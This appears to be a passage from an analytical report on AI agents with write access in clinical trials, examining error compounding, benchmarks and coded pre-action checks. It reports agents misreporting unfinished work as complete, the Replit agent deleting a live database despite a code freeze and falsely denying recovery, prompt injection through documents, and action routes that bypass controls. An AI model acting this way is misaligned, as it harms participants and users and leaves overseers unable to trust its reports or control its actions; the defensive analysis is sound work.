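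Stale or missing data can produce the same outcome even when the instruction is clear. Suppose the manager writes "all sites with approval", but the agent works from last night's copy of the CTMS. If a site's approval was an entry error that someone corrected this morning, the agent will switch the site anyway. Blank fields are worse because they are ambiguous. A blank approval date may mean that the committee has not decided, that nobody has entered the decision, or that one central committee covers several sites and its letter is filed elsewhere. An agent that assumes the last of these will treat all 12 sites as approved.

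An early error does the most damage when later steps treat it as fact. Ngo and colleagues warn that an agent's loop lets errors cascade, since each step builds on earlier results. Part of the problem may be the model itself. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, asked models to keep a running sum over many turns and planted mistakes in the record of the models' earlier answers. The more mistakes they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Recent models that reason before they answer did not show this effect. Better reasoning would not necessarily have prevented the diary error from spreading, however, because once "40 sites to change" is in the agent's working notes, even a model that makes no further mistakes will change all 40.

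A timeout can also lead an agent to perform the same action twice. Suppose the agent asks the diary system to create a daily schedule, gets no reply, and tries again. The system may already have created the schedule before the connection failed, or it may never have received the first request. Repeating the request is harmless if it means "set this site to daily", but if it means "add a daily schedule", participants may end up with two schedules and two prompts a day. A second email is only a nuisance, but a second order for drug kits could leave one site overstocked while another runs short. Burugupalli and colleagues list replay protection, which stops a system from accepting the same message twice, among the things to test when agents pass work to each other.

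Those hand-offs are another weak point. A sponsor might have one agent read the approval letters and another configure the diary. The first correctly finds 28 approvals and 12 missing, but passes on only the summary "amendment approved". The second relies on that summary and correctly configures the diary for an approved amendment. A tester who examined each agent alone would find nothing wrong. Burugupalli and colleagues describe a similar failure in choosing trial sites. In their example, one component correctly extracts the protocol's requirements and another retrieves the right enrolment history, but the hand-off omits the sites' current capacity, so the final ranking is misleading.

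The agent correctly reported that it had changed 40 sites, but this did not mean the amendment was properly in force. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a similar failure in a database task. An agent had to give newly created, rebuilt and recovered tables the same indexes, which are structures that speed up searches. Two tests passed and the agent announced "All tasks complete", but its code skipped the indexes for tables whose keys already had a certain form.

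Agents also report work they never did. One user in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) found that an agent had left 1 of 15 files unchanged after reporting that it had changed it. The problem seems common in file reviews. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) found that 80.4% of reports on incomplete reviews concealed that the review was incomplete. A study manager should therefore check the diary settings directly before accepting that a change has worked.

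Finally, an attacker may have caused the error deliberately through prompt injection. Because the model receives its task and any document or email together as text, it may follow instructions hidden in that material as if the study manager had written them. Agents in trials read much outside material, such as site correspondence and scanned letters. An attacker can choose which action to trigger, so an agent's good record on ordinary documents gives little assurance that it will withstand an attack.

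### How small error rates add up

A task with many steps can fail often even if each step is very reliable. If every step has the same chance p of being right, and the steps are independent, the chance that all t steps are right is:

P(all right) = pᵗ

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and errors are independent, its chance of completing 20 steps without an error is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%, so nearly one run in five contains at least one error. The example amendment could easily take more steps, since three actions at each of 40 sites make 120.

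| Chance that each step is right | All 20 steps right | All 120 steps right | Steps until an error is more likely than not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.2% | 14 |
| 99% | 82% | 30% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 89% | 693 |

The last column applies a formula from Sinha and colleagues, ln(0.5) ÷ ln(p), to the first column and rounds up the result. A small gain in reliability at each step has a large effect. Going from 99% to 99.9% makes the task that an agent can probably finish without error ten times as long.

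This calculation assumes, as Sinha and colleagues state, that every step is equally reliable, that the steps are independent, and that the agent never corrects itself. Real agents depart from all three assumptions. An agent that rereads the diary settings may find and fix a slip, which makes the formula too pessimistic, but some stages of a task are much more error-prone than others. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent compounding as a useful baseline that experiments have not confirmed as a law. In one test it covers, models managed a simulated vending-machine business and made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that collapsed and rarely recovered.

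The most important assumption for the diary is that the agent's errors at different sites are independent. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of wrongly switching each of the 12 unapproved sites. If the 12 decisions are independent, the agent wrongly switches at least one site in about 11% of runs, and in nearly all of those it switches only one. The chance that it switches all 12 is one in 10²⁴. But the agent may decide about all 12 at once, when it interprets the instruction. If that interpretation has a 1% chance of being wrong, the agent wrongly switches all 12 sites in 1% of runs.

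A shared cause makes bad runs rarer but much larger. The average is 0.12 wrong sites per run either way, so a sponsor who looks only at the average error rate cannot tell the two cases apart.

A monitor who compares any one of the 12 sites with its approval letter will find an error that all of them share, but scattered errors could go unnoticed unless someone checks every site. However, a second agent that uses the same model and receives the same instruction is a poor checker, because it may well misread the instruction in the same way.

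People make scattered mistakes more often than they repeat the same one exactly. A tired data manager might wrongly switch one site out of 12, and the contrast with the other 11 would be a clue. A manager who sends the wrong site list to her whole team can cause the same damage as the agent, but several people would have to act on her list, and any of them might remember that a site was still waiting.

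### How far an error gets before someone stops it

How many records an error affects depends on speed and on how long it goes unnoticed. A rough estimate is:

Records affected ≈ actions per hour × share wrong × hours until detection

An agent that files 200 documents an hour and misfiles 2% of them will have misfiled 192 after 48 hours. A person with the same error rate who files 20 an hour, eight hours a day, will have misfiled about six in the same two days. The agent misfiles more only because it works ten times as fast and does not stop at night.

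In the example amendment, the agent finishes its part within minutes, but the diary system keeps acting on the wrong settings. It sends 400 prompts a day, 30% of them to participants at unapproved sites. Those participants receive 360 prompts in three days and 840 in a week. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* treats the delay between an action and its discovery as the safety variable that matters, and this example supports that. Slowing the agent down would barely change these numbers, but a phone call from one coordinator on Monday afternoon could prevent nearly all of these prompts.

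Speed matters more when someone notices the mistake before the task is finished. Suppose a person needs ten minutes to switch each site, and a coordinator at the first unapproved site calls after half an hour. By then the person has wrongly switched three sites and can leave the other nine unchanged, but the agent has already switched all 12.

In their Applied Clinical Trials article, Andrew Mackinnon and Alison Holland of Medable make the much stronger claim that an agent's error could replicate across thousands of processes "in just milliseconds". They offer no evidence for this, and trial software limits an agent's speed in several ways. A language model usually takes a second or more to write each tool call. At three seconds a call, 2,000 separate changes would take an hour and 40 minutes, unless the sponsor ran many agents in parallel. Milliseconds are plausible only if the agent has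 a bulk command, such as one that sets every site to daily. Ordinary database software can then copy the agent's single mistake to thousands of records almost at once.

The new setting still has to reach the phones. Veeva says that its diary product sends approved changes to participants and sites instantly. With some other systems, it says, each site must make sure that participants install an update, and others send data back only once a day. Veeva has a commercial reason to make its competitors look slow, but the comparison suggests that delivery can take anywhere from moments to days. A slow system gives staff more time to stop a bad change, but it also delays the data that would reveal the problem.

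An agent's mistake can realistically change the settings within minutes and affect participants within hours or days. Mackinnon and Holland exaggerate the speed, but their underlying worry is reasonable, because an agent can finish a wrong change before the first person who would object has read the email.

### Harms peculiar to trials

An unwanted diary prompt is a mild case. If the amendment had added a blood test or a higher dose, the same misreading could have led site staff to perform the test or give the dose without committee approval or the participant's consent. Staff would have a chance to refuse, since they would have to carry out the change themselves, but both the schedule and an email would contain instructions to proceed.

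Some errors damage a trial by revealing information that people should not have. In a blinded trial, knowing who receives the drug can affect how participants report symptoms and how doctors judge them. ICH advises that sponsor staff who deal with sites should not have access to treatment assignments unless the trial's design justifies it. An agent connected to both the RTSM and the sites' email combines the access and the site contact that this advice keeps separate. It might tell a site coordinator what a kit contains while explaining a delayed delivery, and restoring the old settings would not undo the disclosure.

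Changes to a diary can also hide safety problems. C-Path's *eCOA FAQs*, from the Critical Path Institute, a non-profit that works on drug development methods, lists adverse events and medication use among the data that electronic diaries may collect. Suppose the weekly diary asks about chest pain and alerts the site if the answer is yes. If the agent builds the daily version from the symptom questions alone, the alert disappears, and everyone may assume that no participant has chest pain. Too many queries can also hide a safety problem. If each of the 120 participants misses one day a week, the edit checks send 120 extra queries a week, about ten per site, and staff may miss an urgent question about a new medicine.

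The sponsor may later be unable to establish what happened. An agent that works through the study manager's account leaves her name on changes she never saw, and her team could spend days working out why she had switched 12 unapproved sites. If the agent also filled in blank approval dates to make the CTMS consistent, the dates it inferred look identical to those taken from letters. ICH expects systems to record changes and, where appropriate, the reasons for them, but the agent's log may lack those reasons. An inspector who finds 12 dates without letters has reason to doubt the other 28 dates as well.

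## Recorded failures and test results

Two groups have described in some detail what happened when they gave trial work to agents: Bayezian, a company that builds AI systems for clinical trials, and i-Cubed, the innovation centre of the Duke Clinical Research Institute. Both used simulated or synthetic patient data, so the errors they report occurred in tests. The recorded cases of agents doing real damage come from other industries, and most of the measurements come from simulated shops, phone companies and hospital records.

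### Bayezian's deviation checkers

A protocol deviation is a departure from the trial's written plan, such as a late visit or a skipped blood test. Study teams usually look for deviations by comparing spreadsheets with the protocol, which is slow. *Deploying Agentic AI* (Osei, 2025) describes a group of agents that Bayezian built to do this checking in a simulated trial. Francis Osei is Bayezian's lead clinical AI scientist, so he has an interest in the method, but he is frank about what went wrong.

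Software first extracted the rules from the protocol and stored them in a form the agents could search. A classifier then sorted each incoming patient document as a screening form or a visit report. Screening forms went to an agent that checked eligibility. Visit reports went to several agents that each checked one thing, such as visit dates, medication or missed procedures. An agent that found a problem passed the case to a second agent, which suggested logging it, writing a report or asking the study team to look at it. A person then validated the decision. In Osei's description, the agents read trial data and raised alarms, and none had the job of changing a trial's settings.

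The agents were fast and consistent on tidy records. They began to fail when the team made conditions more like those of a real trial, with documents arriving out of order, overlapping visit dates and exceptions hidden in footnotes. In one of the most frequent failures, one agent correctly spotted a deviation, but the next lost or misclassified it because it did not receive all the context.

In Osei's most detailed example, the protocol required a lab test on day 14 but allowed it up to two days early or late. The patient had the test on day 13, but the agent found no entry for day 14 and raised an alarm. The system had extracted the two-day allowance and still had it in storage, but didn't include it in the information the agent received for the decision. A reviewer looking at the timeline would have seen at once that nothing was wrong.

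That false alarm wasted some of a reviewer's time. Osei also says that the agents sometimes failed to raise an alarm when a visit window was involved, which is worse because nothing prompts a reviewer to check. Bayezian had chosen agents partly because fixed rules work poorly on messy data, but a fixed rule could have avoided the false alarm by subtracting 13 from 14 and comparing the result with two.

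The team gave the agents shared running notes of the key rules and exceptions, and added handover messages stating what had just happened and what the next agent should do. It also rewrote the prompts in language closer to the protocol's and added checks that each alert had led to a report. Osei says errors became easier to trace after these repairs, but he publishes no error rates from before or after them. The team could have calculated these rates, because clinical reviewers had marked the deviations in a set of patient records for comparison. The account is therefore good evidence of how such agents fail, but it doesn't show how often they do. Osei concludes that the agents helped reviewers concentrate on unclear cases but were not ready to run trials alone.

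### i-Cubed's end-to-end test

i-Cubed gave its agents much more to do. Its Project Loom tested whether agents could carry out a trial's whole workflow under human oversight, using platforms from several technology companies. The Duke Clinical Research Institute (2026), in *i-Cubed Demonstrates AI-Driven Clinical Trial Automation in Major Proof-of-Concept Study*, presented the test as a success in February. The fullest description is an interview with Christoph Hornik, i-Cubed's associate director, in Clinical Leader's *i-Cubed Used End-To-End AI* (2026). Hornik also consults for drug companies and start-ups.

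The test had five phases:

1. The platforms wrote the study documents, including the protocol and consent forms.
2. They prepared the package for the ethics committee, and the test covered its review.
3. They searched synthetic health records for eligible participants.
4. A chatbot screened participants and kept in touch with them.
5. The platforms transferred participant data into the EDC and reported on it.

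These agents also built the EDC's data entry forms and wrote the final clinical study report. Unlike Bayezian's checkers, they therefore created records and forms that later steps relied on.

Hornik reports that the first documents took hours instead of weeks, and that the whole workflow took one to two weeks. All the platforms did well at writing documents and handling data, but none identified the eligible patients in the synthetic records without intervention.

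That last result qualifies the claim that the workflow ran from end to end, because the agents had help deciding who belonged in the trial. Errors at this step also matter most for safety, since eligibility criteria often exist to keep out people whom the drug could harm. Hornik contrasts the one-to-two-week figure with the many months that separate teams normally take, but a real trial also has to wait for patients to enrol and complete their treatment, which a test on synthetic records can skip.

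Hornik calls the data transfer's accuracy "near-perfect" but gives no figure, which matters at the scale of a modern trial. A phase 3 trial with 5.96 million data points would contain about 5,960 wrong values at 99.9% accuracy and about 596 at 99.99%. Whether either number is tolerable depends on which data are wrong. Scattered typing errors in height and weight may not affect the result, but the same number of errors in the dates of side effects could.

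He also found that performance depended heavily on how each company had designed the workflow, trained the agents for trial work and checked their output, so the name of the underlying language model is a poor guide for buyers judging a product's quality. The project also needed comprehensive logs to find failures and understand how the agents had produced an output, which supports Kalvaci's view that audit logs are a basic requirement.

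The October 2026 programme of a research seminar listed a talk on the evaluation by Hornik and Moulik Shah, *An End-to-End Agentic AI Platform to Automate Clinical Trials* (Rethinking Clinical Trials, 2026). An interview with the project's leader is weak evidence of its success but better evidence of its failures, which he had little reason to exaggerate.

Other work also suggests that language models have difficulty with eligibility criteria. Burugupalli and colleagues cite an evaluation in which trial designs written by language models agreed with the reference designs much less often on eligibility criteria and outcome measures than on recruitment and treatment plans. Saram Consulting's *Five Agents, One Protocol, Zero Prospective Validation* (2026) cites a 2024 study of a method for turning eligibility criteria into a form that software can apply. The method had a precision of 0.91 and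 a recall of 0.79, so about 9% of its output was wrong and it missed about 21% of what it should have found.

### Why nobody knows how often trials suffer damage

It is unknown whether an agent has damaged a live trial, and neither the Bayezian account nor the i-Cubed interview describes a case. Burugupalli and colleagues write that direct evidence on agents in clinical development is limited and that much of it is early. They cite a review of agents in healthcare generally that found only seven eligible studies, most of them exploratory or based on simulation.

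Public reports of failures are probably scarce in part because most agents on sale for trials still only read and draft. Buntz reported that Veeva planned to release its Falcon agents only in November 2026, even to early adopters. But a sponsor that found a problem would also have little reason to publish it. It might have to report a serious breach to a regulator without having to tell the public. If a data manager noticed the wrong setting within a day, the trial's records might show only a routine correction under her name.

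The absence of public cases is weak evidence that agents haven't damaged trials. Suppose 200 trials use agents with write access, the agents damage 2% of them, and companies publish one case in ten. Four trials would be damaged, and the chance that none of them becomes public would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. These inputs are invented because companies publish neither the number of trials with such agents nor the number of errors they find.

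Even with complete reporting, it would take many trials to show that agents rarely cause damage. If 50 trials had used an agent and all had honestly reported no damage, the true rate could still be as high as 6%, because at that rate 50 trials would all be clean about 5% of the time. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate after n independent trials without an incident is roughly 3 ÷ n. A sponsor would need about 300 clean trials, all using much the same agent, to show a rate below 1%.

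Some harm may leave no trace in the trial's systems. In SCOPE365's *SCOPE 2026 Conference Track Summary* (2026), Storm Stillman, chief executive of Curebase, warns that clinical teams casually paste sensitive trial data into public AI tools, and that one request may pass through several companies' services. He does not say how many times this has happened, and the leaks he describes are caused by people rather than agents. Still, the trial's audit trail records changes to its own data, so an inspector who read all of it would find no sign that a copy had gone elsewhere.

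### A deleted database, an outage and a disclosure

The best-known case of an agent destroying live data occurred in July 2025, when the investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code. Lemkin had told the agent that a code freeze was in effect, meaning that nothing should change, but it ran a command that deleted the contents of his live database. By Lemkin's account, the database held records on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies. The agent then reported that a rollback could not recover the data, but Lemkin tried one and it worked.

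Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, publicly confirmed Lemkin's main claim, that the agent had deleted production data. He called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had begun automatically separating development databases from production ones. The number of records and the wording of the warnings come from Lemkin, who also published the agent's explanation that it had "panicked". That explanation is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model writes it after the event in the same way as it writes any other answer.

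The freeze was only an instruction to the model. It did not reduce the agent's effective autonomy, because the agent's account could still delete the data. The false report about recovery could easily have done more harm than the deletion, since a less persistent user would have believed it and started rebuilding the database by hand.

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers at Amazon's cloud business had let Kiro, the company's coding agent, make changes the previous December. The agent decided to delete and recreate an environment, and customers lost a service for 13 hours. Amazon attributed the interruption to a person's mistake in setting access rights, and said that it affected one service in one region. The two accounts can both be true, since a person may have granted the agent more access than its task needed, and the agent still chose how to use it. If a trial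 sponsor's root-cause report on a similar failure cited only "human error", it would leave out the agent's choice, which is the part most likely to recur.

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Restoring a backup cannot undo the disclosure of such files or of a blinded trial's treatment list.

Agents in trials could fail in the same way as the agents in these cases, but the damage would probably look different. Coding agents often have access to commands that can erase a whole database, whereas an agent in a diary or EDC product would normally be limited to the functions the vendor provides. A trial agent is therefore more likely to leave a plausible but wrong setting than an empty system. Such an error can last longer than a deletion, even though it sounds less serious. Lemkin could see that his data was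 gone, but the 12 sites in the example amendment would have a working diary and might not notice that it was the wrong version.

### What benchmarks measure

A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with known correct results. Testers count every run, so they can calculate an error rate, which is impossible from incidents alone because nobody counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. In the useful benchmarks here, an agent must finish a task in business or medical software while obeying written rules.

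In 2024 the AI company Sierra released tau-bench, whose design later tests followed. An agent played a customer service worker for a shop or an airline. It had a written policy, tools that could change a database, and a simulated customer who made requests, some of which the policy forbade. Sierra scored the agent by comparing the final database with the correct one. GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Those scores are now out of date, but the test introduced a measure of consistency that is still useful.

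The measure, written pass^k, is the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k attempts. If the agent makes n attempts at a task and c succeed, the estimate for that task is:

C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. Suppose an agent succeeds in six of eight attempts. There are 15 ways to pick two successful attempts and 28 ways to pick any two, so its pass^2 for the task is 15 ÷ 28, or about 54%. The benchmark then averages this figure over all tasks.

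Two agents with the same average score can differ greatly on pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all k attempts, because one may fail occasionally on every task while the other always completes some tasks and never completes the rest.

| Average success | All 8 attempts succeed, if every task is equally hard | All 8 attempts succeed, if the agent always or never completes a task |
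|---|---|---|
| 61% | 2% | 61% |
| 90% | 43% | 90% |
| 97% | 78% | 97% |
| 99% | 92% | 99% |

GPT-4o scored below 25% on the shop tasks, between the two extremes in the first row. At the same average score, an agent that consistently fails certain tasks is much easier for a sponsor to manage than one that fails unpredictably, because testers can find those tasks and avoid assigning them to it. An agent that fails unpredictably may pass every test before release and then fail on the same task in the live trial.

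Scores on such tests have risen fast. A successor, tau2-bench, added phone-support tasks in which the customer also has to take steps, such as changing a setting on the phone. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a score of 97% on these tasks and said no model had exceeded 49% two months earlier. The 97% is the developer's own figure. It is also an average, and the table shows that an agent with that average could succeed in all of eight attempts on as few as 78% of tasks. Models have improved since, so neither score describes an agent that a sponsor would buy in late 2026.

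Two other tests from 2025 examined skills closer to trial work. MedAgentBench, from a Stanford group, contains 300 tasks in a simulated health-record system. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, completed 85% of the tasks that asked for information and 54% of those that required an action such as placing an order. CRMArena-Pro, from Salesforce, tested agents in sales and customer service software. The leading agents completed about 58% of tasks that needed a single exchange and about 35% of those that needed a conversation. They almost never withheld confidential information unless instructed to, and such instructions often made them worse at the task itself. These models are old by now, and current ones would surely score differently. The gap between retrieving information and taking action is worth retesting on a current agent. Confidentiality is also worth retesting, because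 an agent that talks to sites while it has access to treatment assignments would need to avoid revealing them in every message.

Newer evidence from health records suggests that how an agent receives its rules can matter as much as whether it has them. *VirtualTrialHarness* (2026) describes a group of agents that run virtual trials, which imitate a trial using existing patient records instead of recruiting participants. One agent interprets the protocol, and others find the right data sources, select the patients and analyse the outcomes. Physicians and analysts at the Mayo Clinic reviewed how the system put study requirements into practice. The test examined what happened after someone clarified a study requirement, when the agents had to deliver five products describing the patient group.

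In one version, the agents searched a collection of written procedures whenever they needed one. In the other, the system selected the relevant procedures from the same collection and revealed them step by step. The first version delivered all five products in 60.4% of cases and the second in 95.1%. This fits Osei's day 14 example, in which the system had stored the rule but the agent did not have it when it needed it. Of these measurements, this is also the closest to the example amendment, because a requirement changes and several outputs have to change with it. But these figures measure whether all the products were delivered, not whether they were correct, and the system built its outputs from existing records, with no participants waiting for prompts.

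Benchmarks differ from trials in ways that affect how far a score carries over:

- The policy in a benchmark is complete and sits in one place. In the example amendment, the rule that matters comes from ICH, the approval dates are in the CTMS, the letters are in the eTMF, and the study manager's instruction mentions none of them.
- tau-bench gives the same zero to an agent that wrongly refuses a request and to one that completes a forbidden request. For the diary, the first error would delay 28 sites by a few hours, and the second would put 120 participants on an unapproved version.
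- A test database returns to its starting state after every run, so an agent never has to work with the results of its own earlier errors, as it would in the fourth month of a trial.

Burugupalli and colleagues class ToolSandbox and MultiAgentBench as general research tests, and say that neither specifies how a sponsor should assemble and maintain evidence for a regulated use. ToolSandbox checks an agent's tool use at intermediate points as well as at the end, and MultiAgentBench tests how well several agents coordinate. A sponsor can still borrow these methods. It could build a test copy of its own trial with 28 approvals and 12 missing ones, run the agent 50 times, and count separately the runs in which it did too little and the runs in which it switched an unapproved site.

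### Efficiency figures without a source

Companies justify giving agents more freedom by the time and money it saves, so claims about those savings need as much scrutiny as the risks. Saram Consulting could not trace three widely quoted figures to a source: 35% lower monitoring costs, 40–60% faster recruitment and a 70% smaller backlog in medical coding, the work of translating reported conditions and drugs into standard terms. It says that many such statistics come from a single narrative review that cites no primary study for them, and that vendors repeat them word for word. Saram sells AI agents for regulated work and competes with some of the companies it criticises, but a reader can check its claim by asking a vendor for the original study.

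Saram concludes that the evidence generally supports claims about what these systems can do, but not claims about how much they improve things. Its strongest example is EmulatRx, published in *Nature Communications* in July 2026, which uses five agents with roles such as clinician and statistician to draft and criticise a trial protocol. The researchers evaluated it on past patient data, but according to Saram, no trial has yet used a protocol it produced. For ranking trial sites, Saram counts only 2 relevant studies out of 108 and attributes the rest of the evidence to vendors.

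Vendors often word their claims in ways that make them hard to test. ConcertAI advertises agents that "radically shorten" trial timelines. Medable said in 2024 that its AI could halve the 12 to 16 weeks it usually took to deploy a diary app, which gives a baseline but not a measured result. At the SCOPE conference, Rogier Landman of Pfizer described a tool that drafts statistical analysis plans. SCOPE365 reports that the tool cut drafting from days to minutes while maintaining accuracy, and that experts and a separate AI check evaluated the drafts. That claim is more credible than most because it comes with a description of how the drafts were checked, but the drafting time excludes the hours that experts spend reviewing.

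The most striking productivity claim has the same omission. Andrew Mackinnon of Medable told Buntz that with support from agents, someone who now handles 10 sites across two studies could handle 100 sites across five. In a 40-hour week, that would reduce the time available for each site from four hours to 24 minutes. That may be enough if the agents' work is reliable, but if it isn't, the person best placed to notice that a site has the wrong diary may not have time to do so.

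## Coded constraints: rules that check each action before it happens

A sponsor could put a rule in the diary agent's prompt, the text the language model receives with its task, never to change a site that lacks approval. The model will usually follow the rule, but nothing outside the model enforces it. If the model overlooks the rule or misjudges which sites it covers, the diary system still makes the change, much as Replit's database executed a delete command during a code freeze. A coded constraint can block the change regardless of the model's reasoning.

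### Why an instruction is not enough

*PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) compared written instructions with coded checks on 480 tasks built from public records, a quarter of them from the trial registry ClinicalTrials.gov. An agent had to check each record against written requirements and report the strongest conclusion that its checks justified. With only the written requirements to guide it, the agent reported an unjustified conclusion on 26.7% of the tasks. When a separate program logged every check and rejected any conclusion without complete evidence, the rate fell to zero. Most of the experiments used Qwen2.5-32B, a fairly small model from 2024, so a current model would probably do better with instructions alone.

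An agent that breaks an instruction often gets no error message. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) reports tests of agents on the airline tasks of tau2-bench. The tools would cancel any booking, even if the airline's policy forbade it, because the policy existed only in the agent's instructions. With the small model GPT-4o-mini, 78% of the failures were silent, meaning that the final database was wrong but no tool had reported a problem. A diary system that accepts any valid schedule for any site would fail in the same way.

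Stronger models break fewer rules but still break some. The checks that Reddy and colleagues put around GPT-5.2 blocked at least one call in 43 of 250 runs, though some of those blocks may have been mistaken. The researchers did not test whether stating the rules more forcefully in the prompt would have worked as well. It could hardly have helped in one task, where the simulated customer lied and the model applied the right rule to false information. The checks read the booking itself, and agents that had them succeeded in all 16 attempts at that task, while no setup without them succeeded more than once in 16.

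### The path of a checked action

A checked action goes through four steps:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, such as "set site 31 to the daily diary".
2. A checker intercepts the call. It reads the action, its inputs and the relevant state of the system, here the approval record for site 31.
3. The checker allows the call, blocks it, modifies it, or holds it for a person.
4. The checker logs the proposal, the facts it used and its decision, and the agent receives either the tool's result or the reason for the refusal.

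*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has a trigger (the event that starts the check), a condition, and an enforcement (what happens if the condition is true). In one example, the trigger is a bank transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the enforcement is to ask the user. Other enforcements stop the agent, run a preset action, or send the problem back to the model to reconsider. The last option is the weakest because it relies on the model's judgement again.

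The checker also needs facts that the agent cannot invent. Yu, Kim and Choi built the system described in *NOMOS* (2026) at the company Corners. Its checker accepts facts only from the results of real tool calls and the user's own messages. If an attacker plants the sentence "the user has approved this" in a document and the agent repeats it, the checker ignores the claim. A user's confirmation covers only one attempted change. If the attempt fails, the agent has to ask again, since its second attempt may differ from what the user agreed to.

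A bare refusal can leave an agent stuck. In Khosravi and Huo's tests, an agent whose unsupported conclusions were only refused scored an average of 30.1 out of 100 for justified conclusions. The score rose to 45.5 when the program also pointed out which checks could still succeed, and to 59.2, the maximum possible on those tasks, when the program ran the remaining checks itself. A good refusal message for the diary would therefore include the facts that site 31 has no approval for the amended protocol and that the eTMF may hold the letter. But an agent that learns that a blank approval date is blocking its task may fill in the date, so it should not have write access to that field.

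### The rule for the example amendment

No diary change may take effect at a site unless the site has a recorded approval for it and the approval is in force. In pseudocode:

```
BEFORE change_diary(site, new_diary):
    protocol = protocol version that new_diary belongs to
    approval = approval record for this site and protocol

    if approval is missing or has no start date:
        decision = BLOCK, "no approval on record"
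    else if approval.start_date is after today:
        decision = BLOCK, "approval not yet in force"
    else if approval.status is not "active":
        decision = BLOCK, "approval suspended or withdrawn"
    else:
        decision = ALLOW

    log time, agent, site, new_diary, approval, decision
```

Suppose the agent again misreads "implement the amendment" as applying to all 40 sites and proposes 40 changes. At 28 sites, the checker finds an active approval for the amended protocol and allows the change. At the other 12, it finds none and blocks the change, so those sites keep the weekly diary and their participants receive no daily prompts. The schedule should then produce the correct total of 2,080 entries a week.

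The line that looks up the protocol version makes repairs possible. If a site was wrongly switched off the weekly diary, the checker finds that this diary belongs to the original protocol, which the site has approved, and allows the switch back. A simpler rule that blocked every diary change at the 12 sites would also block this repair.

If the agent uses a bulk command, the checker has to apply the rule to each site. It can then either block the whole command or cut the list from 40 sites to the 28 that pass. Cutting the list saves a step, but the reply to the agent must name the 28 sites that changed. Otherwise the agent may tell the study manager that all 40 sites were changed.

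### How the same rule fails

The rule reads the approval record and has no access to the ethics committee's actual decision. If someone misreads a letter about the older protocol and enters it as approval of the amendment at site 31, the checker will find an active approval and allow the change. Participants at the site will then start receiving daily prompts without the committee's approval, and the log will show a correct check. Khosravi and Huo likewise say that the remaining errors in their own system come from wrong requirements or wrong check results.

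The sponsor could make the rule compare two records, the date in the CTMS and the protocol version on the letter in the eTMF. That would catch a typing error in one of them. It would not catch an agent that misread the letter and entered the same mistake in both, because the records would agree. The comparison is much more useful if a person enters one of the two.

The rule also fails if the diary can change by a route the checker doesn't cover. The agent might upload a spreadsheet of site settings through an import function. It could also change the diary by accident, for example if it marks the amendment as implemented in the CTMS, which no rule forbids, and integration software then sends the daily schedule to every site. The checker doesn't run in that case because the agent hasn't called the diary tool.

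In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) offer a way to measure this gap. They list 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight arrangements of controls, including one with no control. They work out from the design alone which routes each arrangement can check, then run a fixed set of 15 actions and compare the control's log with a separate record from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which detects almost everything programs do.

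| Where the control sits | Routes it always checks, by design | What it can see |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway between the agent and its remote tools | 1 of 15 | The full request, including inputs |
| The permission system of the program that runs the agent | 5 of 15 | The tool, its inputs and the session |
| The operating system's kernel | 13 of 15 | Files and network connections, without their content |

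Five of the 15 routes bypass every control outside the kernel, no matter how many of those controls a company combines. In the test that combined a gateway with the agent program's own permission system, eight of the 15 actions took effect without any check. The kernel-level product tested also missed eight actions, including all seven tool calls, because it monitored fewer events than a control at that level can. The kernel would be a poor place for the approval rule anyway, because a control there can detect that a program has contacted the diary server but not which site the program is changing.

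Toyoda and colleagues tested only four of the 15 routes, so most of the list rests on analysis. They replayed fixed actions without a language model, so they did not measure how often a real agent takes an unchecked route. In their results, "checked" means only that a control examined the action, and the control may still have judged it wrongly. Many of the routes also require an agent that can run its own programs, which an agent inside a diary or EDC product often cannot do.

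The best place for the approval rule is therefore inside the diary system, where every change has to pass it, whether it comes from an agent, a spreadsheet or a data manager. Reddy and colleagues found support for this in a simulated shop whose tools already enforced most of the rules. Extra checks on the agent did not improve its success there. It succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without them and 37 with them, a difference that could be chance. A sponsor that buys its diary system may have to ask the vendor to build the rule. Until the vendor does, a reasonable second choice is a separate program that checks the agent's actions before they reach the system.

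### Kinds of rule

The approval rule is a precondition, one of several kinds of coded constraint that a trial might use. Each would have a different effect on an agent that tries to switch all 40 sites.

| Kind of rule | Example | Effect on the 40-site mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed values | Diary frequency must be "weekly" or "daily" | None, because "daily" is allowed |
| Required precondition | The site has an approval in force | Blocks the 12 unapproved sites |
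| Order of steps | Staff training comes before the switch | Blocks every site without a training record |
| Forbidden combination | An agent that has read treatment assignments may not email sites | None, but it protects the blinding |
| Limit on number or rate | At most five sites a day | Stops the agent after five sites |

A limit on the number of changes helps even when no one knows what the agent has got wrong. If the agent takes the sites in random order, a limit of five changes a day means the first day's changes will include an average of 1.5 unapproved sites instead of all 12. The limit also slows correct work, since changing the 28 approved sites would take six days.

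The wording of a rule determines what happens when information is missing. Yu and colleagues distinguish rules that forbid an action while something is true from rules that require something to be true first. If the approval record is blank, "Block the change if the approval has been withdrawn" lets the change through, because a blank record does not show a withdrawal, while "Allow the change only if the approval is active" blocks it. They prefer the second form for anything that involves confirmation or authorisation, and the diary rule uses it too.

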